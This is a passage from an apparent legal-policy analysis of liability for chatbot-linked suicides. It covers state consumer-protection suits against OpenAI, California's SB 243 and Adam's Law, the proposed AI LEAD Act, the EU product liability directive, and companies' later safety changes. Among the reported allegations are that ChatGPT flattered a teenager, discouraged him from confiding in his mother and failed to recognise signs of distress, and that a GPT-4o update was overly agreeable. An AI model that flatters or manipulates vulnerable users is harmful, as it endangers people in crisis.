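The states' second main complaint is that OpenAI collected children's personal information without proper consent. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires some online services to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting information from children under 13. It covers services directed at children and others with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's information.

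Florida argues that breaking the federal law is also an unfair practice under Florida's own act, so it brings all its claims under state law. The state alleges that anyone can start chatting without an account, that a child can register with a false birthdate, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT.

The difficult part is proving actual knowledge. Florida infers it from widespread reports that young children use chatbots, but knowing that some users are under 13 is different from knowing that a particular user is. The state would have a stronger case if ChatGPT's memory had stored a child's statement that she was 11.

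This rule discourages companies from checking ages, because a firm that learns which users are children takes on duties towards them, and one that never asks can say it didn't know. The unfairness claims partly correct this, because Florida lists the lack of an age check as an unfair practice in itself. Montana has also sued under its own privacy law, and a mother filed a proposed class action over children's data the day before the eight states sued, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

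### How the number of violations drives the penalty

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Wilful violations include those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. It is harder to determine what counts as one violation.

Suppose that a court finds OpenAI's safety advertising deceptive and its collection of children's data unfair. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. The numbers in this example are invented but consistent with that:

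| What the court counts | Violations | Total at $10,000 each | Total at $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deceptive advertisement | 5 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Each child under 13 whose data OpenAI collected | 20,000 | $200 million | $2 million |
| Each Florida user who was exposed to the advertising | 2 million | $20 billion | $200 million |

The total penalty would be $50,000 if violations are counted by advertisement and $20 billion if they are counted by user. Florida puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so only the larger penalty would have much effect on the company's finances.

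The $10,000 is a maximum, and judges can set a much smaller penalty when there are many violations. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. The company had to pay without proof that a particular brochure led to a particular patient's injury. The maximum also varies by statute. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the October suits seek up to $50,000 per violation.

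Counting users makes the penalty depend more on a company's size than on its carelessness. A small companion app with 5,000 users in Florida and no safeguards would face a maximum of $50 million, far below ChatGPT's $20 billion, even if ChatGPT were much safer per user. A judge can correct this by setting a higher sum per violation for the more careless firm. Penalties go to the state, so a family that wants compensation still has to bring its own suit.

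### The warnings before the suits

Because a violation is wilful if the company should have known better, earlier warnings may help the states. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Chai AI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). That letter mainly concerned sexual conversations with children, so it is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have known about self-harm. A second letter, in December, covered the dangers to vulnerable users more generally and demanded better safeguards (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

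Kentucky sued Character Technologies early in 2026. The state alleges that Character.AI's human-like design and inadequate safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm, in violation of consumer-protection and privacy laws. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the case the first state action against an AI chatbot, but Utah's 2025 suit against Snap had already included the company's chatbot, My AI.

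Character.AI's bankruptcy reduces the money Kentucky can expect from its case. Bankruptcy usually halts private suits against a company, but a state can generally continue a case that enforces its consumer laws. To collect a penalty, however, the state has to join the other creditors. An order restricting how the app treats minors could still be useful if a buyer keeps the app running.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has not gone as far. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. It used its power to study industries, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, the study appears to have led to no report or enforcement action. If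 the FTC sued, it generally couldn't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, whereas Florida can seek penalties immediately.

The states have their own, much larger inquiry. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena covers minors, older users, health data, engagement and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it was cooperating, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported. Internal test results could show whether the company knew its safety statements were wrong, which for the most part can only be inferred from the public record.

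### Saying less or building something safer

A suit over a false statement can end with the company deleting the statement. Two companies' chatbots might respond equally badly to users in crisis, but a company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers and publishes its test results is much easier to sue for deception than one that says nothing about safety. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to stop advertising safety, which would do no harm, but they might also advise it to stop publishing test results, which would leave parents and researchers knowing less. The Raines have already used OpenAI's published results for GPT-4o against the company.

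Leaving out an important danger can also be deceptive, so silence isn't a complete defence. But a state has to know about the danger before it can challenge the omission, and a company that neither runs tests nor publishes results is unlikely to supply the evidence. The "should have known" standard helps a little, since it lets the state argue that a careful company would have run the tests.

Unfairness claims create a better incentive because they concern what the company did. One unfair practice Florida alleges is offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing". If a court agreed, OpenAI could owe penalties for poor testing without the state having to prove that it led to a death. The state would still have to show substantial injury, and someone would have to decide how much testing is adequate. Nebraska may be able to challenge the design more directly because it is also suing under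 its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

The effect on safety depends just as much on what a judge orders. Florida's original requests included orders to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, to warn of them, and to get parents' consent before collecting young children's data. OpenAI could comply with most of this by rewriting its website and registration page, without changing how the model behaves.

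Florida asked for far more in September, when it moved for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Some of the eight states also want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI shows that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These requests affect development, but they have little to do with how ChatGPT answers a suicidal 16-year-old. It is also unclear what evidence of alignment would be enough to lift the restriction on self-improving models, because researchers have no agreed way to demonstrate that a model is aligned.

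An order between these extremes would probably do more for users in crisis. A judge could require OpenAI to test each new model in long simulated conversations with distressed users, give the results to an independent expert, and fix specified failures before release. These requirements would be clear to the company, and the state could check that it had met them. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026, which included new child-safety measures, suggests that states are more likely to get such terms through negotiation than through a contested ruling.

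The court does not seem to have ruled on Florida's motion by early December. OpenAI is also trying to keep the case from going before a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

### Regulation by lawsuit

OpenAI responded to the October suits by asking for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a milder version of an old objection, that attorneys general regulate by lawsuit. They ask a judge to decide afterwards what one company should have done, whereas a legislature can write a rule in advance for every chatbot. Even before California sued, judges in nine states could each have given OpenAI different instructions, while its competitors received none. After its settlement, Meta similarly urged its rivals to adopt the same measures.

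The states reply that Congress has left them little choice. *Kansas AG Kobach Joins Fight Against OpenAI & ChatGPT* (Tony's Kansas City, 2026) quotes Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, as saying that Congress had deliberated about AI for more than a year while OpenAI harmed people in his state. He argued that attorneys general should act because they can do so quickly. The privacy group EPIC adds in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that no law exempts AI.

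The states have the much stronger argument on deception. Their legislatures banned misleading advertising long ago, and the ban already applies to every company. OpenAI doesn't need a new rule to know that it shouldn't call a product safe if its own tests show otherwise. The objection is more serious for unfairness claims, because a company may not know which safeguards a court will later consider necessary, though the same is true in any negligence case.

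The objection is strongest against public nuisance claims and the demands to restrict new models. Florida defines a public nuisance as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, which could describe many lawful products. Kobach has compared the AI suits with those over opioids, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson because it refused to extend public nuisance law to the marketing and sale of a lawful product. If Florida's motion succeeds, a judge in one Florida county will decide how a San Francisco company may develop models used worldwide. Kobach's point about delay in Congress explains why a state might want this, but it doesn't show that a consumer-protection statute gives a judge that power.

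## Statutes that divide responsibility: California, the AI LEAD Act and the European Union

Legislatures can avoid the objection to regulation by lawsuit by writing rules in advance for every company. California has passed several chatbot laws, two US senators have proposed a federal AI liability act, and the European Union has extended its product liability rules to software. These measures assign responsibility differently. California's main chatbot statute regulates the deployer, the Senate bill would mostly make the developer pay, and the EU directive generally lets an injured person collect from either.

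### SB 243 regulates the company that runs the app

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025. It took effect in January 2026, after the deaths of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and the others whose families sued OpenAI in 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) puts every duty on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. In the lighthouse keeper example, the operator is the firm that runs the storytelling app. The developer of the underlying model does not seem to become an operator just by selling access to it, nor does the user who wrote the character. OpenAI would therefore most naturally be the operator of ChatGPT, and Snap the operator of My AI.

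The statute defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant with memory could easily qualify, even if its maker did not intend it as a companion. The exceptions cover bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health or unrelated topics, and simple voice assistants.

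An operator may not let anyone use its chatbot unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. These requirements cover adults as well as children, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

The law's weakness is that it imposes a duty to "maintain" a protocol. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. A company with a similar record could argue that it had a protocol and followed it, regardless of what its chatbot wrote after each referral. A claimant would reply that a protocol that keeps failing in long conversations is not one "for preventing" the content. The claimant's reading fits the law's purpose better, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

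From July 1, 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and states how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. They don't have to report what happened after a referral. The office will publish the data. The law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. The number of referrals will be difficult to interpret because it rises with the number of users and the sensitivity of the detector, as well as the amount of distress.

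### The $1,000 minimum

Anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue for an order to stop it, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

Suppose an app has no protocol, and a user survives a suicide attempt after writing 40 messages about suicide without ever seeing a helpline number. The minimum award is $1,000 if a court counts the missing protocol as one violation, or $40,000 if it counts each missed referral. The difference matters to someone whose losses are hard to prove, but it hardly matters after a death, because the actual damages would normally be far larger than either figure.

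Plaintiffs must still show that the violation caused their injury. But the award of lawyers' fees could make smaller claims worth bringing, because each side usually pays its own lawyers in an ordinary injury suit in the United States.

SB 243 may also help claimants in an ordinary negligence suit. The statute preserves duties under other laws, and a claimant could argue that breaking it creates a presumption of negligence. SB 243 suits that argument much better than the law against aiding a suicide, which the families suing OpenAI have cited, because a company can break SB 243 without intending anyone's death.

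Washington and Oregon also let injured people sue under chatbot laws passed in 2026, but New York's 2025 law on AI companions leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

### Adam's Law

SB 243 also required operators to tell children that the chatbot was AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. These rules applied only to users the operator knew were minors, so a company that never asked about age could mostly avoid them.

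In 2025, California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025), which would have banned companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other harms. Newsom vetoed it. On September 10, 2026, he signed SB 1119, which is named after Adam Raine and had OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

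Adam's Law largely removes the advantage of not knowing. An operator must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone, as Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain. Several of the protections correspond to his parents' allegations. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), provides the following:

| What the Raines allege | What the law will require for children |
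|---|---|
| ChatGPT's memory stored personal details by default | Memory off by default, though a company may turn it on for users aged 16 and over if it has effective safeguards |
| Adam used ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent can change |
| ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother | Reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking safety concerns to an appropriate adult |
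| It flattered him and expressed empathy in the first person | Reasonable measures against excessive praise and against claims to feel emotion |
| OpenAI never alerted his parents | Notice to a parent with a linked account, or a direct connection to a helpline, if the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat |

When a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the text lets the operator connect the child to a helpline instead of alerting a parent. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents, which overstates the requirement. An operator must also try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

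The condition that the operator has "determined" that a threat exists could revive a dispute from *Raine*. A company could argue that a risk score is not a determination if no employee has read it.

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children, document its testing methods and take reasonable steps against the risks it finds. Independent auditors will check compliance. Their reports will be confidential, but from 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual report on the audits.

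Once the operator has notified a parent or learned of a death or serious injury, it must also keep for at least three years the conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. These records could help families prove what a chatbot wrote.

Public prosecutors can enforce Adam's Law, and a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, can sue the operator. The law gives adult users no right to sue, even if the operator chooses to apply the children's settings to everyone.

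The act's main duties start on July 1, 2027, but it deletes SB 243's rules for known minors without delaying the deletion to that date. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, so the state may not specifically require break reminders during the first half of 2027. The general duty to maintain a suicide-prevention protocol continues throughout.

### AB 316 and the argument that the AI acted alone

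AB 316, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 243, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Unlike SB 243, it covers both developers and deployers, so neither OpenAI nor the maker of a small app built on its model can escape liability by arguing that the model acted on its own.

The two companies can still blame each other. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the act allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. The user's conduct also remains relevant under California's existing rule, which the state Senate Judiciary Committee restated in its analysis of the bill.

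The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the act a "simple but powerful guardrail" and cites cases in which AI allegedly coaxed children into self-harm. The act is simple, but it probably changes less than this description suggests. Even without it, a jury could not have assigned a chatbot a share of the fault, because a chatbot is not a legal person. A company can also still argue that it could not have foreseen the chatbot's reply, which is often what it would mean by saying that the AI acted by itself.

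The act does help a little by forcing the company to argue about foreseeability rather than the model's autonomy. A judge can test a claim about foreseeability against evidence, such as the company's own test results and user reports. A jury has much less to examine when the company claims that the model acted autonomously.

### What the AI LEAD Act would let people claim

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would give individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI.

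The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) classifies every AI system as a "covered product", which would settle whether a chatbot is a product, at least for claims under the act. The bill also counts a model's training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of its design, so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising reply was not part of the design. "Harm" includes death, emotional distress and some forms of psychological manipulation.

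A claimant could sue a developer on four grounds:

- it did not take reasonable care in designing the product;
- it did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings;
- it made a specific promise about the product that the product did not meet;
- the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when used, or misused, in a foreseeable way.

On the last ground, the developer is strictly liable even if it took all possible care. The reference to foreseeable misuse would help a family whose relative disguised a question to get past a safeguard.

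The Senate bill's rule on design defects is less generous to claimants than California's. Under *Barker*, once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. Under the bill, the claimant must prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill ties this requirement to the negligence claim and leaves unclear whether a claimant in strict liability has to meet it too.

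Breaking a relevant safety statute would make the product defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. A developer that also ran an app could therefore lose on the question of defect almost automatically if the app lacked the protocol SB 243 requires. Complying with a safety statute would count in a company's favour but would not guarantee a win.

The bill would not require a developer to warn users about a danger that is open and obvious to ordinary users, but it presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18. A failure-to-warn claim would be harder for an adult who dismissed a clear warning than for a teenager, although the warning would not necessarily defeat a claim about the design.

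The AI LEAD Act leaves some of the hardest questions unanswered. It requires proximate cause without explaining whether suicide breaks the chain of causation. It doesn't mention Section 230, so a company could still raise that defence. It includes a finding that the act does not involve "expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question by making a finding. The bill also has no rule for reducing damages when the injured person was partly at fault.

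### When a deployer would pay

The bill treats a deployer as a developer if it substantially modified the product, or if it intentionally misused the product against its intended purpose and that misuse caused the harm.

A modification is substantial only if it changes the product's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. Fine-tuning through a service that the developer sells would rarely qualify, even if it made a model noticeably worse at handling distress, because the developer could have anticipated that customers would use the service. This definition is much narrower than one based on whether the change made the particular harm more likely, so developers would be responsible for many of their customers' choices.

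Even a careless deployer may owe nothing under the act. A small app that adds no crisis safeguard to a model, for example, has arguably neither modified nor misused it. The court must dismiss the deployer from the federal claim if the developer is in the case and can pay, unless the deployer is liable for its own modification or misuse. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer can be liable for everything the developer would have owed.

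Where both firms are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally covers the whole harm. A court would have to decide whether each firm is liable for all of the harm or only its own portion. If one firm has no money, the second reading could cost a family millions.

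The definitions would also need fixing. A "deployer" includes anyone who uses AI for personal purposes, so a teenager talking to ChatGPT is technically a deployer. A company might even argue that a suicidal user who broke its terms had intentionally misused the product. Durbin and Hawley probably did not intend this, and Congress could easily prevent it by defining users separately from the firms that offer them a model.

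### Contracts, state law and past deaths under the bill

The bill would stop developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm. That might invalidate a clause capping what a developer owes at a year's fees, if a court found the cap unreasonable. The same ban would apply to the terms that companies ask users to accept. This would especially help adults, because they cannot cancel those terms as minors can.

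The act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. A Californian family could probably sue under the act and also bring state claims against the deployer. The bill's dismissal rule covers only actions under the act, though a deployer dismissed from the federal claim might argue that its dismissal implies no state should hold it liable either.

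The AI LEAD Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the death happened earlier. Because its wording on this point is explicit, it would overcome the usual presumption against applying new liability to past conduct, but companies would probably challenge the provision as unconstitutionally unfair.

Some of the bill's supporters would benefit from it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* quotes praise from the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents families suing OpenAI, and from the trial lawyers' association. Senators Peter Welch, Angus King and Marsha Blackburn joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to a May list by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks bills. PolicyRisk's August list omits Blackburn and shows no votes on the bill. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* shows no action on the bill after it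 was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day Durbin introduced it.

The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Durbin is leaving the Senate that month, so Hawley or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The AI LEAD Act would set a minimum that states could exceed. Other federal proposals would pre-empt state AI laws, meaning that states could not regulate AI themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety.

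An executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute. Congress would have to pass a law overriding it, or a judge would have to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress does not appear to have passed a general override as of early December 2026.

The wording of any federal ban on state AI laws would determine what happened to the families' claims. A ban on state laws that regulate AI would most clearly threaten SB 243 and AB 316, because both apply specifically to AI. Negligence and product liability law applies to everyone, so claims based on it would be more likely to survive. But in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred injured patients' negligence and strict liability claims. A broadly worded AI law could bar the families' claims in the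 same way, and they would then need a federal right to sue instead.

An exception for child safety would probably protect Adam's Law, but SB 243's suicide-prevention protocol covers users of all ages. A company could argue that the protocol falls outside the exception when the user is an adult. Adults could then lose a right to sue that minors keep.

### Software as a product in the European Union

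The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. (The original text would have started a day later and left products launched on December 9 under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed the mistake.)

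The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. According to the recitals, which explain the legal rules, this applies whether people install the software or use it online as a service. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore fail under the directive. Versions already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial update counts as a new product from the date of the update.

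The dispute about content remains, however. The recitals also exclude "information", such as the contents of media files and e-books, from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could compare a harmful reply to that column.

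The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn, and its recitals hold manufacturers responsible if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. A claim that a model tends to encourage despairing users is about how the software behaves. As in *Garcia*, claimants would do better to complain about that tendency than about one sentence the model produced.

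A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The test is objective, and courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users and any foreseeable misuse. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The recitals describe this as damage that doctors have certified, that affects the person's general health and that could require treatment. A user with severe depression could qualify, but not one who was merely upset. The AI LEAD Act would cover emotional distress more widely. Relatives' claims for grief depend on national law.

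### Evidence and presumptions

In many European countries, a claimant has little power to obtain a company's internal documents. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company does not comply, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

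Once a claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if that kind of damage typically follows from it. The presumption would rarely help a claimant after a suicide, because suicide usually has several possible causes.

Another presumption looks more useful. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, "in particular" because of technical or scientific complexity, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. A company could reply that the difficulty lies in understanding a person's state of mind, which is not a technical problem. It can also rebut any presumption, for instance with evidence that the person had attempted suicide before using the chatbot.

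The directive leaves national courts to decide whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation, so a family could still win in one country and lose in another on the same facts.

### Developers, deployers and users under the directive

Under the directive, the firm that puts its name on a chatbot counts as its manufacturer, even if it bought the model from another company. The model's developer counts as the manufacturer of a component and is also liable if the model was defective and made the chatbot defective. The claimant can then collect the whole award from either firm. The directive does not require the developer to have participated in designing the chatbot, whereas the rule that Judge Conway applied to Google would in some cases.

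The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the deployer's instructions. A deployer that instructed a sound model to ignore talk of suicide would probably be liable alone. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. A modification can be substantial if it increases the risk in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. This test depends more on the effect of fine-tuning than the Senate bill's definition does.

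The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software. If the new rules had applied to Pierre's death in Belgium, Chai could have been liable for a defect in GPT-J, while the group that trained the model might not have been.

In the European Union, companies cannot use their terms to limit what they owe an injured person. A court can reduce or refuse the award if that person was at fault, but not because someone else also contributed to the harm. OpenAI's claim that people around Adam Raine ignored his cries for help would therefore be a much weaker reason to reduce damages there than in California.

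Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, EU law does not let claimants there enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but they may be unable to read an old definition of "product" as covering an online chatbot.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for negligence claims. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims therefore still depend mostly on each country's own law.

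### One death under each law

Suppose a man of 30 talks to the lighthouse keeper every night and dies by suicide. Every session opened with a warning that the characters are fictional and cannot help in a crisis, and he always dismissed it. The small firm behind the app gave the model an ordinary description of the character but had no protocol for suicidal messages. The large firm's model has a defect that makes it likely to agree with despairing users.

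The loss is $10 million, including $2 million in economic losses. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the user, 50% to the deployer and 30% to the developer. The deployer has $1 million and no insurance. The table assumes that the family proves causation, that the court treats ignoring the warnings as fault, and that neither firm can use a release in its terms:

| Law | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Family receives |
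|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 alone | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| California, negligence | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| California, strict liability | $1 million | $7 million | $8 million |
| AI LEAD Act alone, if Congress passed it | Nothing | $8 million | $8 million |
| EU directive | $1 million | $7 million | $8 million |

Under SB 243, the family can sue only the deployer, which can pay no more than $1 million. In a California negligence case, the user's share of fault reduces the award to $8 million. The developer pays all of the remaining $1.6 million in economic losses and its own 30% share of the non-economic losses ($2.4 million). If the court accepts strict liability for both firms, the developer must also cover whatever the deployer cannot pay.

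Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would dismiss the deployer from the case, since the deployer neither modified nor misused the model and the developer can pay. The $8 million in that row assumes that the court would apply the usual rule and reduce damages for the user's fault. If the court decided that the bill allows no reduction because it doesn't mention one, the developer would pay $10 million. A court might also hold the developer liable only for the part of the harm it caused, and the family would then need a state claim against the deployer for the rest.

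The EU figure is based on the same loss to make the laws comparable, although European courts usually award far less for a death. It also includes an assumed 20% reduction for the man's conduct. The directive does not set a percentage, and a national court could reduce the award by more than that or not at all.

In California, a release might defeat the negligence claim but not the strict liability claim. The SB 243 claim should also survive, because California generally refuses to enforce a contract that excuses a company from breaking a statute. The AI LEAD Act would make an unreasonable release unenforceable, and the EU directive would not allow any release against an injured person.

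Now suppose that the model was safe until the deployer told it to stay in character and ignore any mention of suicide. Under the AI LEAD Act, the developer could argue that an unauthorised modification alone caused the harm, which is a defence to strict liability. In Europe it could blame the deployer's instructions, and in California it could deny that its component was defective. If these arguments succeeded, the family would receive $1 million under every law in the table. None of these laws requires the deployer to carry insurance, although the directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for people whose claims fail because the liable company is insolvent.

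## What companies changed after the lawsuits, and whether it can be measured

Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their chatbots considerably since families began suing them. The changes are easy to date, but it is much harder to tell whether the lawsuits caused them or whether they have made anyone safer.

### The changes in order

OpenAI made some changes before any family sued it over a suicide. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. Three weeks before the Raines filed their complaint, OpenAI introduced break reminders and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). On the day of the suit, it announced plans for parental controls (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). A week later, it said it would soon send some conversations that showed acute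 distress to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer and, in OpenAI's tests, follow safety guidelines more consistently (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025).

Character.AI went further with minors, announcing on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Before the ban took effect, the company would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Australia's eSafety Commissioner says the ban took effect on November 25.

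| Date | Suit, hearing or law | Safety change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | Character.AI announces a helpline pop-up and changes for minors |
| April 2025 | No suit over a suicide against OpenAI yet | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable |
| August 4, 2025 | Still none | OpenAI adds break reminders |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces plans for parental controls |
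| September 2025 | The FTC questions seven companies; Garcia and other parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI introduces parental controls and announces crisis routing |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243; two senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | OpenAI updates GPT-5's responses to distress; Character.AI announces its ban |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
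| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Garcia settles | OpenAI starts using age prediction to give minors a restricted version |
| February 2026 | A judge coordinates the California suits | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| May 2026 | The coordinated suits continue | OpenAI introduces Trusted Contact for adults |
| June to August 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI; 42 states subpoena it | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

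Age prediction relies on signals such as the age of the account, when a person uses it and what they discuss. ChatGPT for Teens applies stricter defaults to accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to teenagers. OpenAI also added alerts to parents about eating disorders and began publishing test results for users under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

### Why the dates do not show the cause

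The timing of Character.AI's ban is poor evidence that lawyers influenced the decision, although the law firm Morrison Foerster drew that inference and may be right. The ban came a year after Garcia sued, five months after Judge Conway let her case proceed, 16 days after Governor Newsom signed SB 243 and one day after the senators proposed their own ban. With so many suits, hearings and bills, almost any safety change will closely follow one of them.

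Character.AI credited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents for its decision to ban children from talking to its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions both the lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers. A company that is being sued has an obvious reason not to say that the lawsuits made it change, so Character.AI's silence about them is little evidence that they played no part.

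OpenAI's best argument that the lawsuits did not cause its changes is that it had already started work on them. It said in September 2025 that it had begun work on parental controls "earlier this year". It also said that by early August more than 90 doctors were helping it evaluate long conversations. Both claims are plausible, and a company would struggle to develop parental controls in the five weeks after the Raines sued. But the suit could still have brought the launch forward. OpenAI wrote on August 26 that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to publish sooner. Those cases were also in the news, so the statement does not separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the press coverage.

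Users sometimes press companies to undo changes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because many of them complained. It retired the model six months later, when most users had moved to newer ones. The lawsuits over GPT-4o may have contributed to that decision, but so may the cost of running an old model for few people.

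Internal documents would be much better evidence than dates of why a company made a change. If discovery produced an email in which a manager approved parental controls in March 2025, before the Raines sued, it would show that their suit did not cause that decision. A September email that mentioned the cost of future verdicts would suggest that litigation did influence it.

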